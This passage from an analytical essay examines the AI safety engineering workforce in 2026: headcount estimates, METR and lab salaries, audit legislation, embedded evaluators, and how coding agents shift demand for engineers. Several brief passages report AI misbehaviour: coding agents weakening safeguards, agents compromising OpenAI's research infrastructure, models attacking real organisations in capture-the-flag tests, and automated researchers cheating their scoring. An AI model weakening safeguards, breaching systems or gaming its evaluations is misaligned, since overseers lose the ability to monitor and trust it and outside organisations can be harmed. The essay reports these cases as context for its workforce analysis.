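open vacancies = posts opened per month × average months to fill one

A lab and a nonprofit can have the same number of vacancies even if only the nonprofit has trouble hiring. If the lab opens ten posts a month and fills each in two months, it has 20 vacancies at any time. The nonprofit also has 20 if it opens two posts a month and takes ten months to fill each.

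The measures are more useful together. If pay and headcount both rise, employers want more people and are finding some. If pay rises while headcount stays flat, employers are mostly bidding for the same people.

### Counting the people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), the best-known headcount, estimates that technical AI safety had about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Two half-time workers count as one FTE. A curve fitted to data from 2010 to 2025 gives growth of 21% a year, which doubles the field about every 3.6 years.

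McAleese guessed the size of each team at 70 organisations from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. The guesses are probably worst for the frontier labs, where outsiders can't easily tell who works on safety. The list gives Anthropic 40 people, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Yet Anthropic's interpretability team alone had 18 people in 2024. If over 35% of Anthropic's 200 or so fellows have since joined the company, that is roughly 70 people, although some may do other kinds of work there. One reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that McAleese's figures for past years keep rising as overlooked groups are found, and suggested that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low. That would put the true number for 2025 between about 900 and 1,200.

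The growth rate is also unreliable, because McAleese assigned each organisation's 2025 headcount to every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it started. Adding up McAleese's list this way gives 386 people in 2022, compared with the 300 that McAleese estimated at the time. Growth from 386 to 604, the exact total for 2025, is 16% a year, while growth from 300 to 604 is 26%. The 16% rate is too low because it leaves out hiring at existing organisations, and the 26% rate is probably too high because the 2022 estimate missed some groups that already existed.

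The count also combines engineers with theorists and with staff at organisations that mainly support other people's research, such as MATS, so it can't show whether engineers' share of the field has grown or shrunk.

At 21% growth, the 2025 total would have reached about 730 in 2026, but this is an extrapolation. Individual employers give some idea of the actual pace. METR, which describes itself as short of people, had about 25 staff according to its *Senior Software Engineer* advert, online by April 2025, and 35 by August 2026. That is growth of nearly 30% a year. In OpenAI's tally of its researchers' effort, safety and alignment work rose 77% between January and September 2026. This suggests faster growth at the labs, though a company can achieve that by moving existing staff.

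Safety teams also compete with the rest of the industry for the same engineers. A reader of McAleese's post estimated that the number of people working to make AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If that number grows by 35% a year and the number of safety researchers by 21%, the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers falls by about a tenth each year.

### What employers wanted in 2026

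Beth Barnes, who founded METR, has made the clearest recent claim of a shortage. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, she would like METR to be many times larger and can raise the money, but can't find the people. METR was then advertising salaries of up to about $503,000. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the lack of staff already limited which questions METR could study, particularly those about how models reason internally, and wanted the field to be ten times bigger.

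Barnes, like Jones in 2021, is an employer describing her own needs. But her claim is more specific, because METR offers high pay and still has work that nobody is doing. In March 2026, METR listed one of its four research streams, measuring what models can do, as paused, but gave no reason. It advertised for people to run its evaluations that month and again in August, which could mean that the post is hard to fill or that the team keeps hiring.

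METR and Anthropic have widened the range of engineers they advertise for. METR's general advert for a research engineer, online by May 2024, listed cybersecurity as one of several bonus skills. By 2026, METR was advertising separate jobs in cyberforensics (the investigation of computer break-ins) and cloud infrastructure. At Anthropic, Jones wanted strong generalists in 2021, the interpretability team wanted people to build data pipelines in 2024, and by 2026 the company was also advertising for engineers to run evaluations and monitor models in use. These adverts don't show how many people each organisation hires, because a single advert can fill several posts.

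In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute listed eight openings on its job board. Four were expressions of interest, which collect names for possible later jobs. The other four were for an engineering lead, a senior software engineer, a research team leader, and an engineer or scientist on the alignment red team. McAleese estimated that the institute had 50 technical staff, so four definite posts would be an ordinary amount of hiring. The expressions of interest might mean that the institute wants more people than it has the budget for, or that it likes to have candidates ready.

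### Pay for similar jobs

Salaries in this field have risen, but comparing the lowest figure from one year with the highest from another makes the rise look much bigger than it was. METR's adverts allow a fairer comparison because several from different years are for similar work.

| METR job | When advertised | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | By May 2024 | $180,000–420,000 |
| Machine-learning research engineer or scientist | Mid-2025 | $158,000–276,000 |
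| Senior version of the same job | Mid-2025 | $276,000–420,000 |
| Technical staff, evaluation execution | August 2026 | $286,000–503,000 |
| Senior software engineer | By April 2025 | $240,558–318,138 |
| Cloud infrastructure engineer | March 2026 | $285,548–428,581 |

METR advertised a top salary of $420,000 for people who build and run evaluations in both 2024 and 2025, then raised it by 20% in its 2026 advert for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. The minimum seems to have risen by 81% in a year, from $158,000 to $286,000, but METR has probably stopped advertising a junior grade, since the new minimum is close to the 2025 minimum for senior staff. The middle of the range rose by about 13% between the 2025 senior job and the 2026 job.

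Even that figure is uncertain. In March 2026, METR advertised a research job with some management duties at $250,000 to $450,000, with much more possible for exceptional candidates. The midpoint of that range is $44,000 below the midpoint of the evaluation range. The gap between these two METR adverts from the same year is about as large as the apparent rise in pay since the year before.

The two software jobs at the bottom of the table are a weaker comparison, since the infrastructure post requires eight years of specialised experience. The cyberforensics job, which paid $402,048 to $578,583 in August 2026, is new, so there is no earlier salary to compare. A rise in average pay across METR's adverts would therefore partly reflect new specialities.

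METR pays far more than a typical employer of AI specialists. LinkedIn reported in August 2026 that the typical American AI vacancy listed about $177,000, compared with $80,000 for other jobs. METR is competing with the frontier labs, and on its *Careers* page it describes its base salaries as competitive with theirs. Anthropic's 2026 adverts for interpretability engineers and scientists listed $315,000 to $560,000, about 10% more at both ends of the range than METR's evaluation job.

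### The 91% rise in AI safety vacancies

In autumn 2026, LinkedIn's chief executive, Daniel Shapero, told the company's Talent Connect conference that vacancies related to AI safety had risen 91% in 12 months. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) includes the figure but not the number of vacancies or the job titles LinkedIn counted.

It describes the field broadly, from technical researchers to analysts and policy specialists. It illustrates pay with four jobs: a data scientist on OpenAI's safety team, an analyst at Anthropic who enforces usage rules and works on child protection, a strategist for child and family safety policy at Google, and a programme manager in a compliance team at Meta. None is a research engineering job. If LinkedIn counted jobs like these, most of the rise could have happened outside alignment research.

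Suppose there were 1,000 such vacancies a year earlier, 100 of them for research engineers. There would now be 1,910. If research engineering had not grown, the other 900 would have roughly doubled to 1,810. If all the growth had been in research engineering, those 100 vacancies would have become 1,010. The headline figure is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how demand for research engineers has changed.

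McAleese estimates that non-technical AI safety work, such as policy and advocacy, grew from about 100 FTEs in 2022 to 500 in 2025, while technical work only doubled. So any measure that combines the two will tend to exaggerate the growth in technical jobs.

The 91% is still evidence that companies want more people to work on safety in the broad sense. By comparison, LinkedIn found that American AI vacancies had roughly doubled since 2023, or grown about 26% a year, while global hiring was 30% below its pre-pandemic level. InternetUA also reports a 169% rise in vacancies for AI forensic analysts, who investigate AI systems after something goes wrong. Those jobs sound closer to METR's cyberforensics job, but the speciality is new, so the rise may have started from very few vacancies.

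Growth in applications is even weaker evidence about the supply of engineers because, as with fellowships, the same people may be applying to more places. Burleigh (2026), in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*, reports that employers now find it harder to know who can do the job.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Some of the new demand comes from a change in how outsiders check the labs. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and called on the other frontier companies to do the same. The following month, Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment, desks and access to its internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.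 In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, another evaluation group, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Six people are about a sixth of the staff METR had in August. The same arrangement at five companies would take 30 people, but METR's staff page listed only 25 under "technical staff" in November. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it lacks staff, it isn't independent enough, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Hiring would fix only the first of these problems.

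The work also requires an unusual mix of skills. METR's cyberforensics staff will spend up to several weeks at a time inside a lab, usually with one to four colleagues, investigating incidents that can involve tens of thousands of actions by a model. They have to reconstruct what happened from the logs, build software to help sort the transcripts, and write findings that a company's board or a government can rely on. METR requires experience investigating serious security incidents from start to finish. ARENA's five-week bootcamp doesn't teach this kind of investigation, so the obvious candidates are experienced security investigators who learn about language models later.

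### Laws that require audits

Legislators have begun to write similar work into law. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes several American proposals for independent verification organisations, which would audit AI companies without belonging to the industry or the government. The proposals would give these organisations different duties, so they would need different staff. The last column in this table is inferred from the duties.

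| Measure | Status in mid-November 2026 | What auditors would check | Main skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Passed in July | Whether a company keeps its own safety promises | Compliance, security assessment |
| Mass Wins Act, Massachusetts | In conference in the state legislature | The same every year, plus the catastrophic risks of models about every four months | Compliance, and research engineering for the risk evaluations |
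| FRONTIER Act, federal | Introduced in the House, unlikely to pass before the new Congress | Whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough | Risk assessment, enough engineering to judge the safeguards |

Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that the Illinois law describes "a profession that does not exist". The complaint is fair if the auditor has to judge how dangerous a model is, but less so if the auditor mainly compares a company's records with its promises. Cybersecurity assessors already do similar work, and some have started selling it to AI companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai has a commercial interest in the question, since Schellman provides accredited AI assurance, but firms like it could supply part of the workforce.

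Risk evaluations are harder to staff. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for independent audits, points out that important details of a company's safeguards are often confidential and take expert judgment to interpret. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for testing them. An auditor who relied on old tests would soon miss things, so somebody has to keep building new ones.

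By a rough estimate, the Massachusetts bill might require about 50 people. Suppose it covers five companies, each risk evaluation takes six people eight weeks, and each annual compliance audit takes six people six weeks. Three evaluations and one audit come to 180 person-weeks per company, or 900 for all five, which is a year's work for about 20 people. Permanent teams of six at the same companies would take another 30. The total is tiny for a large industry, but it is twice METR's technical staff. If the law required separate evaluations for each of three models per company, the evaluations and audits alone would need over 50 people.

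Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, told Irwin that regular auditing is "a really intensive ask" but probably achievable with a strong effort. The law professor Kevin Frazier said that few people can answer both technical questions and questions about how a company governs itself. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are drafting a federal bill that would have the government do some of the auditing until there are enough independent auditors.

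Proposed audit requirements are poor evidence of current demand, because it is risky to hire staff for a bill that may fail. California's SB 1047, which raised the idea of outside audits, failed in 2024, and New York's legislators dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act before it became law. In December 2026, Transformer, the publication Irwin writes for, described three major federal proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*, and none of them was law. The Illinois law and Anthropic's existing teams are stronger reasons to hire.

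### Do the labs simply pay more?

Perhaps there are enough capable engineers, but too many of them work for the labs. Salaries give this explanation some support. The middle of METR's base pay range for evaluation staff is only about $43,000 below the middle of Anthropic's range for interpretability staff, but METR can't offer shares. If the Anthropic employee also received a hypothetical $300,000 a year in shares, the gap would be about $343,000. METR's president, Chris Painter, expects more lab employees to join METR once there is a clear system of regulation, despite the lack of shares, so uncertainty about whether outside evaluation will last may also be putting people off.

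This makes Barnes's claim that money isn't the limit harder to interpret. An employer with enough money can keep raising its offer until it fills its posts. Paying each of METR's 25 listed technical staff an extra $300,000 would cost $7.5 million a year. If METR could raise that, its shortage exists partly because it has chosen not to pay more. There are sensible reasons for that choice, since donors may object and higher pay might mainly attract people from Redwood Research or UK AISI.

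If employers have ten posts and only seven qualified people exist, three posts stay empty however much anyone pays, and higher salaries only determine which three. The total shortage falls when people join from outside the field, including lab employees who currently make models more capable, but not when someone moves from Anthropic's alignment team to METR. Schons and colleagues estimate that consultancies employ 1,121 skilled engineers, which suggests that there are people to recruit, provided that someone can supervise them.

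How much redistribution could achieve depends on how many safety researchers the labs employ, and headcounts are least reliable for the labs. McAleese's list counts 604 people in the field, only 85 of them at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If that were right, hiring half of those 85 would add only about 43 people to outside groups. If the labs have several hundred, hiring half would greatly enlarge METR and similar groups. But the labs also report shortages, as Anthropic's interpretability team did in 2024, and losing people would make those worse.

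Former lab staff also bring conflicts of interest. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies but acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to people at the labs. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, all of METR would probably be disqualified from checking Anthropic. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a similar complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that has called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Many of these organisations share board members, advisers and funders. Strict independence rules would exclude some of the people who know the labs' systems best, so a regulator would have to choose between a small pool of experienced evaluators and a larger one that needs training.

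## What coding agents do to the engineering shortage

If coding agents can build experiments, an employer with ten engineering jobs and only seven qualified people to fill them may no longer need the other three. But it may also run more experiments because each one takes less work to build, and then need more people to look after them. Demand for engineers could therefore fall, rise or shift to other skills.

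Suppose a lab runs only experiments like the 20-day deadline experiment, with 11 people doing the engineering and 9 doing everything else, such as writing tasks, reading pilot transcripts and reviewing results. It finishes 20 experiments in a month of 20 working days. Now suppose agents make the engineering five times faster.

| What the lab does next | Experiments a month | People on engineering | People on other work |
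|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its output the same | 20 | 2.2 | 9 |
| Keeps its 20 staff and moves some to other work | 36 | 3.9 | 16.1 |
| Keeps all 11 engineers building | 100 | 11 | 45 |

The agents are equally good in every row. The rows differ in how much research the lab wants and whether it can find people for the other work. To keep all 11 engineers building, the lab would have to hire 36 more people who can write good tasks and spot a faulty scorer. The middle row is easier to achieve if the engineers can learn those jobs.

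A fivefold speed-up is also a generous assumption. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that research engineering was about 1.4 times faster at the start of 2026 and later about 1.6 times faster at OpenAI and Anthropic. At 1.6, the experiment takes 15.9 days instead of 20. The lab's 20 staff could finish about 25 experiments a month, with about nine people on engineering instead of 11. Ordinary growth can offset that reduction. If the lab also grew by 30%, roughly METR's recent pace, it would need 11 engineers again.

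### What agents finish without help

The speed-up varies a lot between tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on the research tasks that its staff hand to agents. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those involving code that serves models. EconoTimes reports that in October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

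Another AI system, which OpenAI calls an "agentic classifier", judges whether the agents succeeded. OpenAI explained in September that its published rates excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. For example, if 300 of 1,000 tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the true rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so those rates may not be comparable with September's.

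Researchers may also have changed what they delegate, as OpenAI cautions. If agents always succeeded at 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, an increase in the easy share of delegated tasks from 22% to 60% would double the success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. But OpenAI found in September that its researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks than before, which could instead hide some of the agents' progress.

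A success rate is not yet a saving of time, because somebody has to write the request and check the result. Suppose a task takes an engineer three hours, and requesting and checking take 30 minutes in total. If the agent fails, the engineer does the task by hand. The expected time is then

0.5 + (1 − q) × 3 hours

where q is the agent's success rate.

| Success rate | Expected time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
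| 23% (two-to-four-hour tasks, March) | 2.8 hours | 1.1 |
| 25% (serving code) | 2.8 hours | 1.1 |
| 46% (two-to-four-hour tasks, October) | 2.1 hours | 1.4 |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 1.1 hours | 2.7 |

On these assumptions, delegation saved little time in March, and it still saves little for serving code. If requesting and checking took 45 minutes instead of 30, an agent with a 25% success rate would save nothing. The calculation somewhat understates the savings, since a failed attempt can leave useful code and the engineer can do something else while the agent runs. But it also assumes that the engineer notices every failure.

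Coding agents complete many tasks only with human help. According to OpenAI's September post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI also asked 101 people a hypothetical question about what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If this means six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, assuming output is proportional to headcount.

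Activity has grown much faster than that. The Rundown AI reports that agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR measured improvement on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but this was not a controlled experiment. The two measures come from different companies, but an elevenfold rise in running time need not mean eleven times as much research.

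Some engineering work at OpenAI seems to have shrunk. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal channel for technical support also declined, apparently because researchers were asking agents instead.

Agents have also created work for other engineers. OpenAI reported on October 20 that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Someone has to notice such a change, undo it and make it harder to repeat. The 77% rise in staff effort on safety and alignment at OpenAI between January and September happened while agent use was growing rapidly. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, transfers of existing staff and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident.

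### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic Fellows Program, August 2026) tested whether agents could run a whole cycle of alignment research, from idea to result. The study used ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), jailbreaks and leaking private information. The failures were in small models, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

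For each failure, the system worked like this:

1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods.
2. Five automated researchers, built on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a way to train the problem out of the model. Each wrote a short paper about its method before seeing any result, so that it could not invent the reasoning afterwards.
3. A monitor compared the code with the paper and rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.
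4. The automated researcher trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it.
5. The result went onto a shared leaderboard and forum, and the automated researcher began again. This continued for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

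If a model scored 0.6 before training and 0.8 afterwards, the method closed half the gap to a perfect score. The automated researchers tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests, which is the nth root of the product of the n values. The geometric mean is lower when results are uneven, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and 2% on a third would score 25%, compared with 61% for an ordinary average.

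On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a test the automated researchers had never seen. The improvement carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also did better than the untrained models in almost all the Petri audits.

The check on the model's other abilities was much weaker. It rejected a method only if the trained model was clearly worse in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Each test had 200 to 300 questions, so a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. Instruction-following fell on all ten failures, and on five it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged. Production engineers have to avoid drops like these, so the study automated an easier version of their job.

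For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each and proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. On average, the automated researchers outperformed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Giving them a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

Chen and colleagues point out that the contest was uneven, because the automated researchers constantly revised their ideas and the people couldn't revise theirs after seeing a result. The winner was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck helped. If all 150 were equally good and each measured score was typically off by three points, the best would appear about eight points better than it was. The unseen test makes it unlikely that luck explains the whole margin over the human ideas, but the measured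 margin is probably larger than the true one.

An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five automated researchers for the full 48 hours costs about $960, less than the $1,200 one person received for eight hours. The $960 doesn't include the GPUs or the work of the people who built the system.

Those people did a lot of engineering. They examined about 25 questions and 25 model answers from every candidate test before admitting it, and chose models with room to improve. They also used the operating system's access controls to hide the unseen tests, and built the monitors, which were necessary because 39 of 1,601 methods involved cheating. Most of the cheats trained the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. Choosing the tests mattered too, because methods that optimised a single test did not generalise.

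A final experiment was closer to real production. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, by writing training data. The resulting model scored 65% in an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Although the early version had already received some alignment-related training, the result is still impressive for 2,400 training examples, and it makes it hard to argue that only human engineers can do this work at the scale companies do it.

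Clear scoring made all of this possible. When a program can test a method within minutes, an agent can try hundreds and keep the best. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only over days of work, and see no way to optimise against failures that nobody can yet measure. Building good measures will therefore probably become a larger part of the engineering, at least until agents can do that too.

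### Can agents choose the research?

Coding agents that build experiments quickly help little if they build the wrong ones. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell good AI safety proposals from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals where the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt strongly confident.

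The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, the error bar is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than chance. Most other models were close to chance. On a separate set of 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%, which suggests that part of its difficulty was in comparing answers to the same question.

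People didn't find the job easy either. Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, about what guessing would produce. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping the clearest cases. Their test also measures agreement with researchers, who could all be wrong. The low initial agreement among experienced people is a caveat for employers who believe human research taste will remain scarce after agents take over the coding.

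Another test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), gave a very different result. It measured how well models design experiments once somebody has chosen the problem. The tasks included selecting training data and defending a model against hostile prompts. A "Researcher", either a person or the model under test, described each experiment in words. A "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code and reported the result. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one H100, a powerful GPU.

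Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of eight tasks, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. If an expert needed 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier averaged 2.3 across the tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, including GPU time, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts.

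The results differ from those on TASTE partly because the tests measure different skills. TASTE tests judgement with no chance to try anything, while a Researcher in TasteVal can run an experiment, look at the score and think again. Newer models don't fully explain the difference, because Claude Opus 5 performed near chance on TASTE but had a multiplier of 1.12 on four TasteVal tasks, about level with the best experts.

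Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how much knowing the scoring method helps. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 on versions of the four tasks that hid how scoring worked. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the experts whose attempts set the standard never attempted the harder versions. Still, the result fits the automated alignment researchers' success on problems with good tests. Real alignment questions are often more like the versions with hidden scoring, because researchers have to decide what counts as progress.

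Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, a weakness that matters for safety work. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. In the deadline experiment, a researcher who skipped these repeat runs might report a five-point effect that was due to chance.

Models also didn't invent anything fundamentally new. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 final submissions, and it found no component that was new to the literature. It found none in the human submissions either. Originality may matter less for this kind of research than people think, or 40 GPU-hours may be too little to show it.

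Agents may also complete a project that experts then reject. In an August 2026 study by Kirgis and others, agents finished the engineering of two papers, but the original authors rejected the agents' research. Two papers are too few to give a failure rate, but the study shows why an employer can't assume the research is complete when the code is finished.

In interviews that The Rundown AI describes, OpenAI staff criticised coding agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage over AI in ideas.

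TasteVal's set-up may matter as much for the engineering shortage as its headline result. The 24 experts described the experiments they wanted, and an agent wrote all the code. Opus 4.8 did about as well when it both designed and coded the experiments as when it only designed them, and doing both cost about half as much. For small machine-learning experiments with quick, reliable scoring, it already looks hard to justify having a separate person turn a scientist's instructions into code.

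### Should funders still pay for implementation?

In March 2026, David Africa argued against funding implementation capacity. Results since then support at least part of his argument. A career change into alignment engineering typically takes a year or more, and OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. If a funder pays to train someone in routine coding, the price of that skill may therefore fall considerably before the training is finished.

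But implementing ideas with agents also costs money. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's use would cost $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, which is more than METR's top advertised salary for evaluation staff. The same use by all 25 of METR's listed technical staff would cost $15 million a year. A group could manage with much less. One automated researcher at $4 an hour, running all year without a break, would cost about $35,000 in model use. Still, a small nonprofit that needs no more programmers may need a large grant to implement its ideas.

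The case against funding engineers is also much weaker for some jobs than for others. The table applies the newest results to the work described above. Its last column is a judgement about the next year or two.

| Work | Evidence on agents | Likely effect on demand for people |
|---|---|---|
| Coding a well-specified experiment | Opus 4.8 built the experiments in TasteVal | Falls per experiment |
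| Watching training runs | 79% success at OpenAI | Falls, except for handling the failures |
| Fixing measured faults in a model | Automated researchers improved all ten | Falls per fault, while work on measures grows |
| Code that serves models | 25% success at OpenAI | Little change yet |
| Containment and monitoring of agents | Agents have weakened safeguards | Rises |

An agent could write most of the code for a sealed network, but a company would be unwise to let an agent judge the safety of the network meant to contain it. In the 2026 capture-the-flag tests, one open connection let models attack real organisations. For containment work, an employer is paying partly for someone who can check the work and answer for it, and that need falls only slowly as agents' success rates rise.

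Funders can also overestimate how much agents and engineers will help if something else is limiting the research. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with new restrictions. Computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. In the week after August 7, when OpenAI added rules for the Astra model, the computing allocated to Astra-class training fell by a further 59.2%, though use of other models offset about 85% of that loss. OpenAI had plenty of agents and some of the best-paid engineers in the industry, but for those weeks its security rules determined which experiments could run.

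The survey of OpenAI's staff also suggests that losing a given share of computing power hurts a team more than losing the same share of its people, since staff valued keeping agents at 40% of a team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. The balance may be different at a nonprofit than at a wealthy company, but funders could ask alignment groups the same question before deciding what to pay for.

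In 2021, Jones expected that even the first prototype of an experiment would be an engineering problem. For many experiments an agent can now build that prototype, so Jones's argument no longer holds in its original form. It is still strongest for large shared systems, security and the tests that agents work against. Strong engineers remain valuable in those areas, but they need to understand measurement better than Jones asked for.

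### Fewer first jobs?

Employers have reported that senior engineers gain more from AI tools than juniors do. A small change to the earlier calculation shows why. Suppose a senior engineer would take three hours to do a task without an agent and needs 20 minutes to request and check an agent's attempt, while a junior would take six hours and needs 90 minutes.

| Agent's success rate | Senior's expected time | Junior's expected time | Junior's time relative to senior's |
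|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 3.0 hours | 6.0 hours | 2.0 times |
| 23% | 2.6 hours | 6.1 hours | 2.3 times |
| 46% | 2.0 hours | 4.7 hours | 2.4 times |
| 79% | 1.0 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.9 times |

At a 23% success rate, the junior would be slightly better off without the agent. At higher rates both get faster, but the senior's lead grows because checking takes up a larger share of the remaining time. If two juniors cost the same as one senior, an employer would have had no preference before agents arrived, but would then increasingly prefer the senior. The times are invented, and juniors who are good at checking could reverse the result.

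Engineers also learn how to check experiments in their first jobs. A junior engineer who has spent months finding out why runs fail will recognise a suspicious log later. If agents do the two-to-four-hour tasks, fewer junior engineers will get that practice, and employers may have fewer senior engineers to hire in five years. Individual employers have little reason to prevent this, because competitors can hire the people they train.

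There is little evidence that this has already happened in alignment research. METR seems to have stopped advertising a junior grade for evaluation staff, but it gave no reason, and it was also taking on work that requires experience. OpenAI's safety effort grew partly through new hires, but the figures don't show how many were early in their careers.

Agents could also make juniors easier to employ. Alignment groups lack people to supervise newcomers, and part of supervision is answering routine questions about software. If those questions take up a third of a senior researcher's supervision time and an agent can answer them, a researcher who could supervise three juniors could take on four or five. The decline in OpenAI's office hours suggests that agents already answer many such questions. Agents help less with the rest of supervision, such as explaining why an experiment isn't worth running.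 TASTE found even the best model well behind experienced researchers at that task.
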